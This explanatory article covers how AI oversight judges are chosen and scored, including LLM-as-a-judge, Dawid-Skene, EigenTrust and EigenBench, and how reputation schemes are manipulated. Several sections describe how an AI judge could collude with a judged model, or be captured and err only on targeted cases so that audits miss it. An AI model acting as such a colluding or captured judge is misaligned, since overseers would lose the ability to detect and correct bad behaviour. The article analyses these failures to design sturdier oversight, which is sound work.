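# Choosing judges for AI oversight when the most trusted overseer can fail

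## What judges do in AI oversight and how reliance on one can fail

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, so that someone can correct, restrict or withdraw a system that behaves badly. Nearly every form of it depends on a judge, which is a person, AI model or organisation that assesses a system and whose verdict others act on. The judge may be a contractor comparing two chatbot answers, a language model grading thousands of answers an hour, or an outside laboratory testing a system before its public release. The judged model is the AI system being assessed.

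Developers usually choose the judge they trust most. That is sensible, but everything based on the verdict then depends on one judge being accurate, honest and free of outside control. The judge becomes what engineers call a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone makes the whole scheme fail.

### What people do with verdicts

Judges are used most directly in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. A program can often compute the reward for arithmetic or code by checking the answer, but no program can do that for an essay or personal advice, so a judge has to supply the reward. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers now often give the task to a large language model (LLM) with written instructions, which researchers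 call LLM-as-a-judge.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) has a simple version of the arithmetic. One model writes a list of criteria for the task, and a judge rules on each criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted average of the rulings:

s = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where a_k is the ruling on criterion k and w_k is its weight. Suppose three criteria have weights 2, 1 and 1, and an answer meets the first two. Its reward is 3/4. If the judge wrongly rules that the answer fails the heaviest criterion, the reward drops to 1/4, and training steers the model away from an answer it ought to repeat.

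Judges' verdicts are also used as test scores. Public leaderboards and companies' internal evaluations commonly use a single AI judge, according to *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026). Large claims can rest on such scores. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one whose behaviour best fits what its makers intend. It measured this with an automated audit of behaviour, on which Opus 5 had outscored three other Claude models.

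Developers use verdicts to help decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Anthropic sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and tests new models against them, using automated tests, trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, outside assessors, and red teams (experts who try to draw out harmful behaviour). For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, two chemistry experts rated the model's help with weapons development as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0 on the same scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic also doubted the scoring of one automated biology test, because it could reject workable designs and pass useless ones. The company weighed this evidence and made the final determination. It could not say with confidence whether the model had passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied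 that threshold's protections. It ruled that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

OpenAI likewise judged its own product in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. It rated the model's cybersecurity capability as Critical, a first for an OpenAI model, and released it with stronger safeguards. Governments sometimes influence releases too. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed US officials what the model could do and, at their request, began with a small group of trusted partners.

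Other verdicts concern the company rather than the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI security centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines a system card, the technical report that a developer publishes about a model and its safety testing. It compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models, so its findings don't show whether the models are safe.

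Judging gets harder when the judge knows less than the model it judges. Researchers have two main ideas for handling this. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and point out each other's errors, so the judge only has to decide which argued better. In weak-to-strong oversight, a weaker judge supervises a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model learns what the judge intended without copying its mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which rewards from weaker supervisors still improved strong models, as long as the rewards pointed in the right direction.

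### Why designers settle on one judge

The obvious reason to rely on one judge is accuracy. If one judge is right more often than the rest, sending a case to any other judge seems to sacrifice a little accuracy. There is decent evidence that a single language model can be accurate enough to be worth choosing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared strong models' verdicts on chatbot answers with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. Agreement exceeded 80%, about the rate at which the experts agreed among themselves. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge and human raters decided whether responses broke a given rule. The AI judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. On that task, the AI judge could more or less stand in for another human rater, though this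 agreement doesn't show whether the raters were right.

Cost also favors reusing a judge. A team has to write instructions for each judge and check its verdicts against human ones, but after that, judging another hundred thousand cases is cheap. Lower-cost judges can also match the most capable ones on tasks with well-specified criteria. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* extends this finding to citation checking.

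Another reason to rely on one judge is to apply a single standard. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The two judges agreed on 76% of the questions. If a company split its tests between them, a model's results would depend partly on which judge it got. Using one judge removes that problem, but its verdicts can still vary. On average, 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the same judge's majority. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts on ordinary pairs may well be more consistent.

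These are good reasons to rely on one judge, but doing so concentrates risk. If one judge decides every case, nobody is in a position to notice a mistake it makes every time, and anyone who wants a false verdict needs to bribe, hack or persuade only that judge. If the same judge supplies both the reward in training and the score in testing, the test will tend to miss errors introduced in training. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on other models' use of software tools, judges without access to the correct answer hit a ceiling of 77–82%. The researchers advised against relying on any single judge, particularly where a wrong approval could affect a power grid or a patient.

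Wahi (2026) spent months running systems in which one language model kept rewriting a prompt to earn better scores from another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi argues that a mistaken verdict used once gives one wrong score, but in such a loop it leads the system to keep changing the prompt in the wrong direction. Wahi's solution was to keep the AI judge as an adviser and let fixed mechanical checks overrule its approvals.

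### Trust and trustworthiness

Choosing the most trusted judge can be unsafe because trust does not reliably follow quality. In *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu (2008) describe trust as one party's best estimate of how trustworthy another is, and that estimate can be too high or too low. For a judge, trust is how much others rely on it, and trustworthiness is how reliable it is. DeFigueiredo et al. also observe that people take bigger risks with those they trust more. An overrated judge therefore does more damage than one that everybody knows is poor, because people give it more of the important cases.

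A judge of any size can repeat a score exactly and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models each score 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.275, where 1 would be a perfect match) and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B repeated its score for fewer answers, 92.3%, but came closer to the human raters, with a correlation of 0.340 and scores about 10 points too high. A team that chose the more consistent of the two would have chosen the less accurate one. Both models are small and dated, so the figures are poor evidence about the best judges of 2026.

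Security engineers define a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy. Trust in this sense describes a risk more than it indicates reliability, and that roughly fits a sole judge.

### Biased, captured and colluding judges

A biased judge errs consistently in one direction, even without a motive. Wahi describes an AI judge that rated software on a five-point scale and gave 4 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory and crash under sustained load. A human expert gave the service 1. The same judge gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Telling the judge to look harder would probably not have helped, because it had not overlooked the defect but had mistaken it for a strength.

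From the outside, a biased judge just looks strict or lenient, and asking it again gives the same answer. Comparing its verdicts with ground truth (the correct verdicts, known independently of the judge) will expose the bias, but only if the comparison includes the kind of case it gets wrong. Averages can completely hide the damage to a model trained on its verdicts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. When tested after training on questions it had not been trained on, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When the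 researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten them. Neither its overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate showed that it had stopped answering most questions in this category.

A captured judge is one that someone else controls or influences, and it rules wrongly where that party wants it to. The captor could be a company that pays for the evaluation, or an intruder who has altered an AI judge's instructions. A captured judge is harder to spot than a biased one because it still rules as well as before on cases its captor does not care about, and that good record keeps it in use. Its errors favour one party's interests, which can reveal the capture if someone notices the pattern.

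Collusion means that the judge knowingly passes bad conduct by the judged model. The two need not communicate. If they are copies of one model, each might predict what the other would do and act on that prediction. An outsider sees a judge that raises no alarms and a model with a clean record, which is also what they would see if the judge were honest and the model well behaved. The judge may also be accurate about every other model, so a good record elsewhere is weak evidence against collusion.

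An AI judge might be too lenient with a model from its own family for several reasons. It might favor answers that sound familiar, which is bias. It might knowingly protect the other model, which is collusion. Or the company that built both might have tuned the judge to be lenient, which is capture. A single false pass seldom shows which of these happened. The difference matters because clearer instructions or a corrected scale may help with a biased judge, but will do little about one that deliberately withholds the correct verdict.

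### An example with three judges

Suppose three judges can rule on a long run of cases, each with a correct verdict of pass or fail. Judge A is right in 90% of cases, and Judges B and C are right in 80% each. Their errors are independent, so A being wrong on a case doesn't make B or C any more or less likely to be wrong on it. This is a generous assumption for AI judges, since all six in *AgentJudgeBench* failed in similar ways on hard queries. In this example, a captured judge is always wrong on the cases its captor cares about and as accurate as before on the rest.

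A designer who can use only one judge and knows only these figures will choose A, because its verdicts are right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for each of the others.

Suppose someone captures A and cares about one case in a hundred. A's accuracy falls from 90% to 0% on those cases, but only to 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%, overall. An auditor who compared 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts with ground truth could easily miss the change, because chance alone typically shifts the accuracy measured on a sample of that size by about one percentage point. A designer who went by overall accuracy would still choose A, since 89.1% is well above 80%.

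## How judges are scored and selected

The designer choosing among Judges A, B and C already knew how accurate they were. In practice, designers have to estimate this. If they have the correct verdicts for some cases, they can count each judge's errors. If they don't, they can look at how often the judges agree, or have the judges vote on one another.

### Accuracy on cases with known answers

To score a judge, evaluators compare its verdicts on a set of test cases with the correct verdicts, which usually come from human experts. The judge's accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the two match.

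That percentage doesn't show which way the judge errs, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, grading a model that gets half its questions right. In every 100 answers, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 correct ones and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, so the model appears to be 60% accurate. Grading more answers won't remove this error, but anyone who knows the two rates can:

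true accuracy = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5

The main obstacle is a shortage of correct verdicts. Ahn (2026) notes in *AGORA* that the human-rated sets used to check AI judges are small. One popular set has 1,600 news summaries and another has 360 lines of dialogue. A judge's accuracy also changes with the task, so each new use needs its own set. Small sets make the results less certain. Chance typically shifts the measured accuracy of a judge like A by three percentage points on 100 cases, but by only one point on 1,000.

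Measuring how well a model's judgments match people's is a better way to choose a judge than going by the model's reputation. Ahn compared 14 AI judges with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, agreed best with people on all three, ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its lead was narrow, with a correlation of 0.566 on summaries against 0.550 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.432 on translations against 0.427 for GPT-5. Newer models have overtaken all of these, but a team that picked the most famous of them would have paid more for a slightly worse judge.

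Designers usually use the accuracy figures to keep the best few judges and drop the rest, which can waste information. If judges err independently, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. Judge A, at 90%, gets a weight of 2.2, and B and C, at 80%, get 1.4 each. When B and C both say "fail" and A says "pass", their combined 2.8 outweighs A's 2.2. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, "fail" now has a 64% chance of being right. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its negative weight reverses its vote.

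*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping all judges with dropping the weak ones, using four benchmarks and between 38 and 174 real judges on each. It used half of each benchmark's correct answers to estimate the judges' accuracy and correct their combined probabilities. Before the correction, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy. After it, keeping only the five most accurate judges gave worse probabilities than keeping every judge, with an error 19% to 123% higher on a measure that penalises confident mistakes most. A weak judge's dissent is a useful sign that a case is hard. This is a reason to keep some mediocre judges when users need to know how sure to be of a verdict, for instance to decide whether to send it to a person.

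### Predicting reliability for each case

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how a judge's reliability varies from case to case. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system that estimates each judge's reliability separately for each text. It uses ten AI judges' scores for a set of texts, human experts' scores for the same texts, and measurable features of each text, such as its length, readability and topic. For each judge, task and criterion, the researchers trained a separate program to predict how likely the judge's score was to be close to the expert's.

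Faced with a new case, the system ranks the ten judges by that probability, keeps the top K and takes a weighted average of their scores. The weight of judge i is

w_i = r_i / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

where r_i is its predicted reliability. The researchers chose K beforehand, by trying different values on data they had set aside. If K is 3, the predicted reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the judges' scores are 5, 2 and 2, then the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the final score is 3.35. A plain average would be 3.

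Li and colleagues tested Jury-on-Demand on summaries and on answers that a model had written from retrieved documents. They measured its agreement with human experts using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items and is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Jury-on-Demand reached a tau of 0.68 when judging whether the retrieved documents supported an answer. Fixed weights for all ten judges gave 0.65. A plain average of all ten gave 0.58, which was worse than the 0.63 from the best single judge.

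Jury-on-Demand had the highest average on all six combinations of task and criterion, though its advantage was sometimes negligible. On one set of questions about research papers, it scored 0.44 for completeness and the best single judge scored 0.43, a difference much smaller than the variation of about 0.08 from run to run.

The gains came from differences that don't show up in an overall figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as other judges on short answers, but it gave top marks to many long answers that the documents didn't support. The system therefore chose it less often for long answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a source supported a summary but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete.

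Like plain accuracy, this method needs expert scores, which it uses for training. It also generalized only partly to subjects missing from its training data. Choosing among judges can't help when a case is hard for all of them. The system failed more often on long, complex answers, where even its top choices had low predicted reliability.

### Agreement with other judges

A designer who doesn't know the correct verdicts can still compare judges with one another. The simplest score is a judge's average agreement with the rest. It rewards conformity, so an accurate judge among poor ones gets a bad score.

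Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to do better. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may assess the same patient and nobody knows the right answer. The only input is a table of who gave which verdict on which case. The output is a probability for each possible correct verdict on each case, and an error table for each judge. The table lists how often the judge gives each verdict when the correct one is "pass", and how often when it is "fail". The computation goes as follows:

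1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each judge's error table, and how common each correct verdict is, as if the provisional answers were right.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer on each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities as the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that the correct verdict on a case is k is proportional to

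π_k × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

where π_k is how common k is overall, y_j is judge j's verdict, and θ_j(k, y_j) is how often judge j gives that verdict when the correct one is k.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied a version of the method to five dentists who had checked dental X-rays for decay. On 789 teeth the fifth dentist saw decay and the other four saw none, so a score based on agreement would have made the fifth look careless. In the estimated error tables, the first four dentists recognised 90–99% of healthy teeth but only 41–71% of decayed ones. The fifth recognised 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones, so none of the five was best at both.

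Using these tables can reverse a majority vote. One of the first four dentists called only 2% of healthy teeth decayed and caught 60% of decayed ones. If that dentist and the fifth see decay in a tooth and the other three don't, the vote is 3 to 2 that the tooth is healthy. But if a fifth of all teeth are decayed, the formula gives about a 70% chance that this one is, because the other three dentists often miss decay.

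The method can also produce overconfident probabilities when there are few cases. Dawid and Skene's data came from anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. Pullin and colleagues analysed these ratings in two ways. The quicker way, which uses only the best-fitting error tables, gave one patient a 98% probability of being in the second category. Allowing for uncertainty in the tables reduced this to 62%. For 40 of the 45 patients, the answer was almost certain even after allowing for this uncertainty.

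AI judges fit easily into this scheme. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats each combination of a model and a prompt as a separate rater, so the error tables can also show which wording makes a judge less reliable. Small samples are a problem here too. Ahn combined five AI judges' ratings of 1,600 summaries, and the combined ratings correlated at 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries the advantage almost vanished, at 0.529 against 0.526. A five-point scale gives each judge an error table with 25 cells, and with 50 summaries most cells have fewer than five observations.

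Ahn's own method, AGORA, uses only five numbers per judge, one for how closely its ratings follow quality and four for the cutoffs between ratings. With 50 summaries it reached 0.550. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and the Dawid-Skene result from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. The weights AGORA gave to 14 judges, without any human labels, also correlated fairly well with the judges' agreement with people (0.65 to 0.82), which makes AGORA a decent first screen before anyone pays for expert verdicts.

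All these calculations assume that the majority is right more often than not. The Dawid-Skene formulas fit the data equally well if "pass" and "fail" are swapped and every good judge is treated as a bad one, so someone has to choose between the two versions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the version that agrees with most of the votes. The method also assumes that judges err independently. If all the judges on a panel make the same mistake, there is no disagreement from which to detect it.

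### Votes by judges on one another

A third approach is to have the judges rate one another and combine the ratings into a reputation score for each judge. Adding up the ratings would give a poor judge's opinion as much weight as a good one's. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed giving more weight to the opinions of those who are themselves trusted.

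They designed EigenTrust for peer-to-peer networks, where people download files directly from one another's computers and some participants ("peers") supply fake files. Each peer i starts with a tally s_ij for every other peer j, the number of good downloads from j minus the number of bad ones. The algorithm replaces negative tallies with zero and divides each by the peer's total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

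Normalised local trust scales each peer's trust in others to add up to 1, so no peer gains influence by handing out enormous ratings. Normalising loses some information. A peer that cheated peer i and a peer that i has never met both get zero from i. Equal values show that i trusts two peers equally, but not whether it thinks both are excellent or both mediocre.

The score t_j of peer j is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

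t_j = t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + t_n c_nⱼ

Every score depends on the others, so the algorithm starts with equal scores, applies the formula to get new ones, and repeats this until they settle.

Take three judges, A, B and C, whose accuracy is unknown. A trusts B 0.5 and C 0.5. B trusts A 0.8 and C 0.2. C trusts A 0.6 and B 0.4. In the first round, A's score is (1/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.6), or 0.467. In the second, B's opinion counts for 0.300 and C's for 0.233, so A gets (0.300 × 0.8) + (0.233 × 0.6), or 0.380. The scores swing back and forth by less each time:

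| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.380 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.307 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.399 | 0.321 | 0.280 |
| Settled | 0.414 | 0.315 | 0.270 |

The first round is the unweighted average of the votes. Further rounds reduce A's lead, because A's supporters have lower scores than A, and A splits its own influential vote evenly between them. Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. The full algorithm also gives some fixed trust to peers chosen in advance, known as trust anchors.

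How a designer uses the scores matters as much as how they are produced. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest peers under two rules. Under the first, everyone downloaded from the available peer with the highest score. That gave the peer more chances to earn trust, so its score rose further until it handled nearly every request it could. A different peer became dominant in each run, which suggests that early luck played a large part. Under the second rule, a peer's chance of selection was proportional to its score, with a 10% chance reserved for peers that had no reputation yet. In the example they report, the busiest peer supplied 8% of downloads. In networks with malicious peers, the second rule kept out fake files as well as the first.

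If a judge earns trust only on the cases it receives, always choosing the top scorer could make one judge a single point of failure, even when the candidates are equally good.

### EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) applies EigenTrust to AI models that judge one another's values. The inputs are a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a "constitution", a written list of criteria for a value such as kindness or conservatism. Two models answer a question without knowing the criteria. A third, which doesn't know who wrote the answers, comments on each using the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

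From thousands of these comparisons, the researchers estimated how strongly each judge favours each model. They put the estimates into a trust table, where entry T_ij is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the group. EigenTrust then computes scores from the table.

Chang and colleagues interpret a model's score as the share of turns it would serve as judge in an endless series of turns. One model judges first, then names as its successor the model whose answer it rates highest, and each successor does the same. In the example above, A would be the judge for about 41% of the turns, B for 32% and C for 27%.

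Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of eight models for kindness and would serve about 17% of the turns, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Llama 4 Maverick ranked last and would serve about 9%. The models' ratings of themselves were quite different from these results. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but ranked sixth, and Claude 4 Sonnet ranked third despite giving itself the lowest marks of any model.

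To see whether people would agree, seven people, including some of the researchers, made about 400 comparisons each. The researchers calculated how far apart each pair of judges was in its trust in the eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models match people about as well as people match each other. However, their average for people includes each person's distance from themself, which is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises the average to about 0.37, which makes the models look slightly better than the researchers said. Seven people is a small group, and the comparison tests the models' individual verdicts, not whether weighting those verdicts by reputation improves them.

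A second test used questions with known answers. Fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA, then judged, without an answer key, which of two models' answers was right. The ranking based on the resulting scores was close to the ranking by true accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.77. Of the 105 pairs of models, 12 were in the wrong order. Agreement this close would happen by chance about once in 200,000 tries.

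That is an impressive result for a method with no access to the answers, but the method was less good at finding the best model. The most trusted model, Qwen3 Next 80B, was only fourth in accuracy, with 73% of answers correct. Grok 3 Mini was the most accurate, with 84%, and came third in trust. Kimi K2 was third in accuracy and eighth in trust. A designer who simply chose the most trusted model would have lost 11 percentage points of accuracy compared with choosing Grok 3 Mini.

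The test is also weak evidence for weighting votes by reputation. The scores ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, and an equal share would be 0.067, so the least trusted model had over 60% as much influence as the most trusted. A plain average of the votes would probably have produced a similar ranking.

### Whether a model that behaves well also judges well

Both EigenTrust and EigenBench assume that those who do well at the task are also good judges of others. Kamvar and colleagues argue that peers who are honest about their files are likely to rate others honestly. Chang and colleagues call the equivalent assumption a key premise of their method but doubt it holds for every value. They expect kind models to be better at recognising kindness, but think plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

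The GPQA test can't settle whether models that do a task well also judge it well, because it is unusually favourable to that premise. A judge choosing between two answers to a science question mostly needs to know the answer, so doing the task and judging it take nearly the same skill. The two skills can differ more when the task is replying kindly to a distressed person, because a model could write kind replies out of habit and still fail to spot a flattering but harmful one.

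There is some evidence that behaving well and judging well are separate skills. In the Jury-on-Demand tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged some qualities of a text well and others badly, so a single score for good behaviour is unlikely to predict how well a model judges each quality. Judges also have faults unrelated to their values. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano compare answers without commenting on them first, it chose whichever answer came first in 42% of pairs. Having it comment first reduced this to 24%, with no change to the model's values. A proper test of the premise would measure each model's behaviour and its accuracy as a judge separately, then check whether better-behaved models judge more accurately.

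The premise is least reliable when someone has a reason to exploit it. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, list collusion and fake reviews among the known weaknesses of scores like EigenTrust's. Kamvar and colleagues had already simulated a form of collusion in which some malicious peers supplied only genuine files, then used the reputation they earned to vouch for others that supplied only fakes.

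## How reputation scores can be manipulated

Once a reputation score decides which judge gets the cases, people have a reason to manipulate it. Most of what researchers know about such manipulation comes from online marketplaces, recommendation sites and file-sharing networks, where strangers had to rely on one another and anyone could open another account for free.

### Five attacks

Each of the common attacks breaks an assumption that the score depends on.

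| Attack | What the attacker does | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | Poses as many participants to gain votes or reputation | Each account belongs to a different party |
| Mutual praise | Joins a group whose members all rate one another highly | Raters are independent of those they rate |
| Slander | Gives honest rivals bad ratings | A bad rating reflects bad conduct |
| Earning trust and spending it | Behaves well until trusted, then cheats where it pays | Past conduct predicts future conduct |
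| Whitewashing | Abandons an account with a bad record and returns under a new name | An account with no record has no past |

People have used most of these manipulations for years. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market in which people paid for votes on the news site Digg. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an analysis of Steemit, a social network that pays for popular posts, which found many automated accounts downvoting other people's content. The programming site Stack Overflow discourages this by deducting a point from a voter's own reputation for downvoting an answer. EigenTrust counts negative tallies as zero, so a peer can refuse to trust a rival but can't reduce the trust that others give that rival.

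Defences against whitewashing tend to hurt honest newcomers. If every new account starts with no reputation, an account gains nothing by changing its name, but a good new judge gets few chances to prove itself. Reserving some downloads for newcomers helps, but Kamvar and colleagues saw that an attacker with thousands of identities could fill the reserved pool, sending one fake file from each identity and then discarding that identity. Honest newcomers would then hardly ever be chosen. They proposed making it harder to join, for example by setting each newcomer a puzzle that computers of the time couldn't solve.

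A company choosing among a dozen AI judges controls who is on the list, so thousands of fake accounts are little threat. It might still end up with several variants of one model under different names. A bigger worry is that a judge could earn trust and then misuse it, as a captured judge can. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't deal with a peer that sends a virus in one request out of a hundred and a genuine file in the rest. Judge A, captured for one case in a hundred, would behave the same way.

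### Two impossibility results

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones such as a function that gives everyone the same score. A reputation function turns ratings into scores. It is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings, not the participants' names. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their standing by adding fake identities.

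The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Judge A has the highest score and Judge C has a low one. C creates a fake version of every judge and makes the fakes rate one another exactly as the real judges do. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of ratings, so it must give the fake A the same score as the real A. C then controls an identity tied for the highest score without having fooled any honest judge.

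This argument assumes that identities are free and unlimited, that C knows the ratings, and that the function uses no outside information about which identities are real. Treating even one participant as special breaks the symmetry, and Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof.

Even a reputation function described as Sybil-proof can let an attacker gain votes through fake identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) discusses a function based on maximum flow. It treats ratings as pipes whose width is the amount of trust, and one participant's score for another is the most trust that could flow from the first to the second. Trust can reach an attacker's fake identities only through the attacker's own pipes, so no fake can outscore the attacker. But the function computes each score separately, so a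 thousand fakes could each match the attacker's score. If every identity with that score gets a vote, the attacker controls all of their votes. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare the total reputation of all the fakes with what the attacker earned honestly, and they call a function resistant only if that ratio stays finite as the number of fakes grows.

DeFigueiredo and colleagues proved that every consensus-based reputation function is exploitable unless it ignores second-hand opinions altogether. A function is consensus-based if each participant has one score that is the same for everybody, like a seller's rating on eBay, and personalised if the score depends on who is asking. A function is exploitable if people whom a user distrusts can change a score that the user sees.

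The proof needs little more than these definitions. If a shared score responds to ratings at all, some group of raters can change it. Some user might distrust that entire group, and because there is only one score, it changes for that user too. This standard is demanding because it includes a user who distrusts everyone and counts any change, however small. The theorem shows that a shared score can't be safe from every user's point of view, but not that an attacker can do much damage to it.

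A personalised function can meet the standard. In an example from DeFigueiredo and colleagues, a user trusts a judge if a chain of high enough ratings leads from the user to the judge. With a cutoff of 0.5, a user who rates Judge A at 0.6 trusts A, and also trusts Judge B if A rates B at 0.7. No such chain reaches a distrusted judge, so its ratings can't connect the user to anyone else, and withdrawing them can't break an existing chain. The user also won't trust any fake identities the distrusted judge creates, however many there are.

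This result seems compatible with Cheng and Friedman's theorem, although DeFigueiredo and colleagues think the two conflict and that Cheng and Friedman overlooked personalised functions. A personalised function calculates scores from one user's point of view. It therefore treats one participant as special, and the theorem does not rule out that kind of asymmetry.

The guarantee only covers manipulation by judges that the user doesn't already trust. If someone captures a judge the user trusts, that judge can give high ratings to any number of fake judges, and the user will trust them all. Personalised scores therefore offer little protection when a highly trusted judge fails. They are also awkward when everyone needs the same answer, such as whether a company may release a model.

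### What a trust anchor changes

EigenTrust avoids full symmetry by using trust anchors. In each round, a fixed share a of all trust goes to the anchors, and the ratings decide where the rest goes:

t_j = (1 − a) × (t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + t_n c_nⱼ) + a × p_j

where p_j is judge j's share of the anchors' weight, and is zero for any judge that isn't an anchor.

Two colluding judges in a group might trust only each other, while every honest judge gives 5% of its trust to the pair and the rest to other honest judges. Without an anchor, 5% of the honest judges' trust passes to the pair in each round and none comes back. If the pair starts with 20% of the trust, it has 52% after ten rounds and 94% after fifty, and its share keeps growing toward 100%.

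Now suppose that 15% of all trust goes to one honest anchor in each round. The pair's share, x, settles where

x = 0.85 × (x + 0.05 × (1 − x))

which gives 0.0425 / 0.1925, or about 22%. That is far better than 100%, but still more than four times what the honest judges give the pair directly, because the two colluders keep passing the trust to each other and lose only 15% of it per round.

If the anchor is one of the colluders, the extra 15% goes to the pair instead:

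x = 0.85 × (x + 0.05 × (1 − x)) + 0.15

The solution is x = 1, so the pair again gets all the trust. With three equally weighted anchors, one of them in the pair, the pair would get 48%.

Giving the anchor more weight protects against colluders elsewhere. With a weight of 50% per round, an honest anchor would limit the pair to just under 5% of the trust. But the anchor would then have at least half of all the trust, so the scheme would be close to relying on a single judge.

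Kamvar and colleagues say that the choice of anchors is important and that no anchor should belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave open how to choose them in general. Having few anchors makes it less likely that one is dishonest, but it gives each more weight, so one bad choice does more damage.

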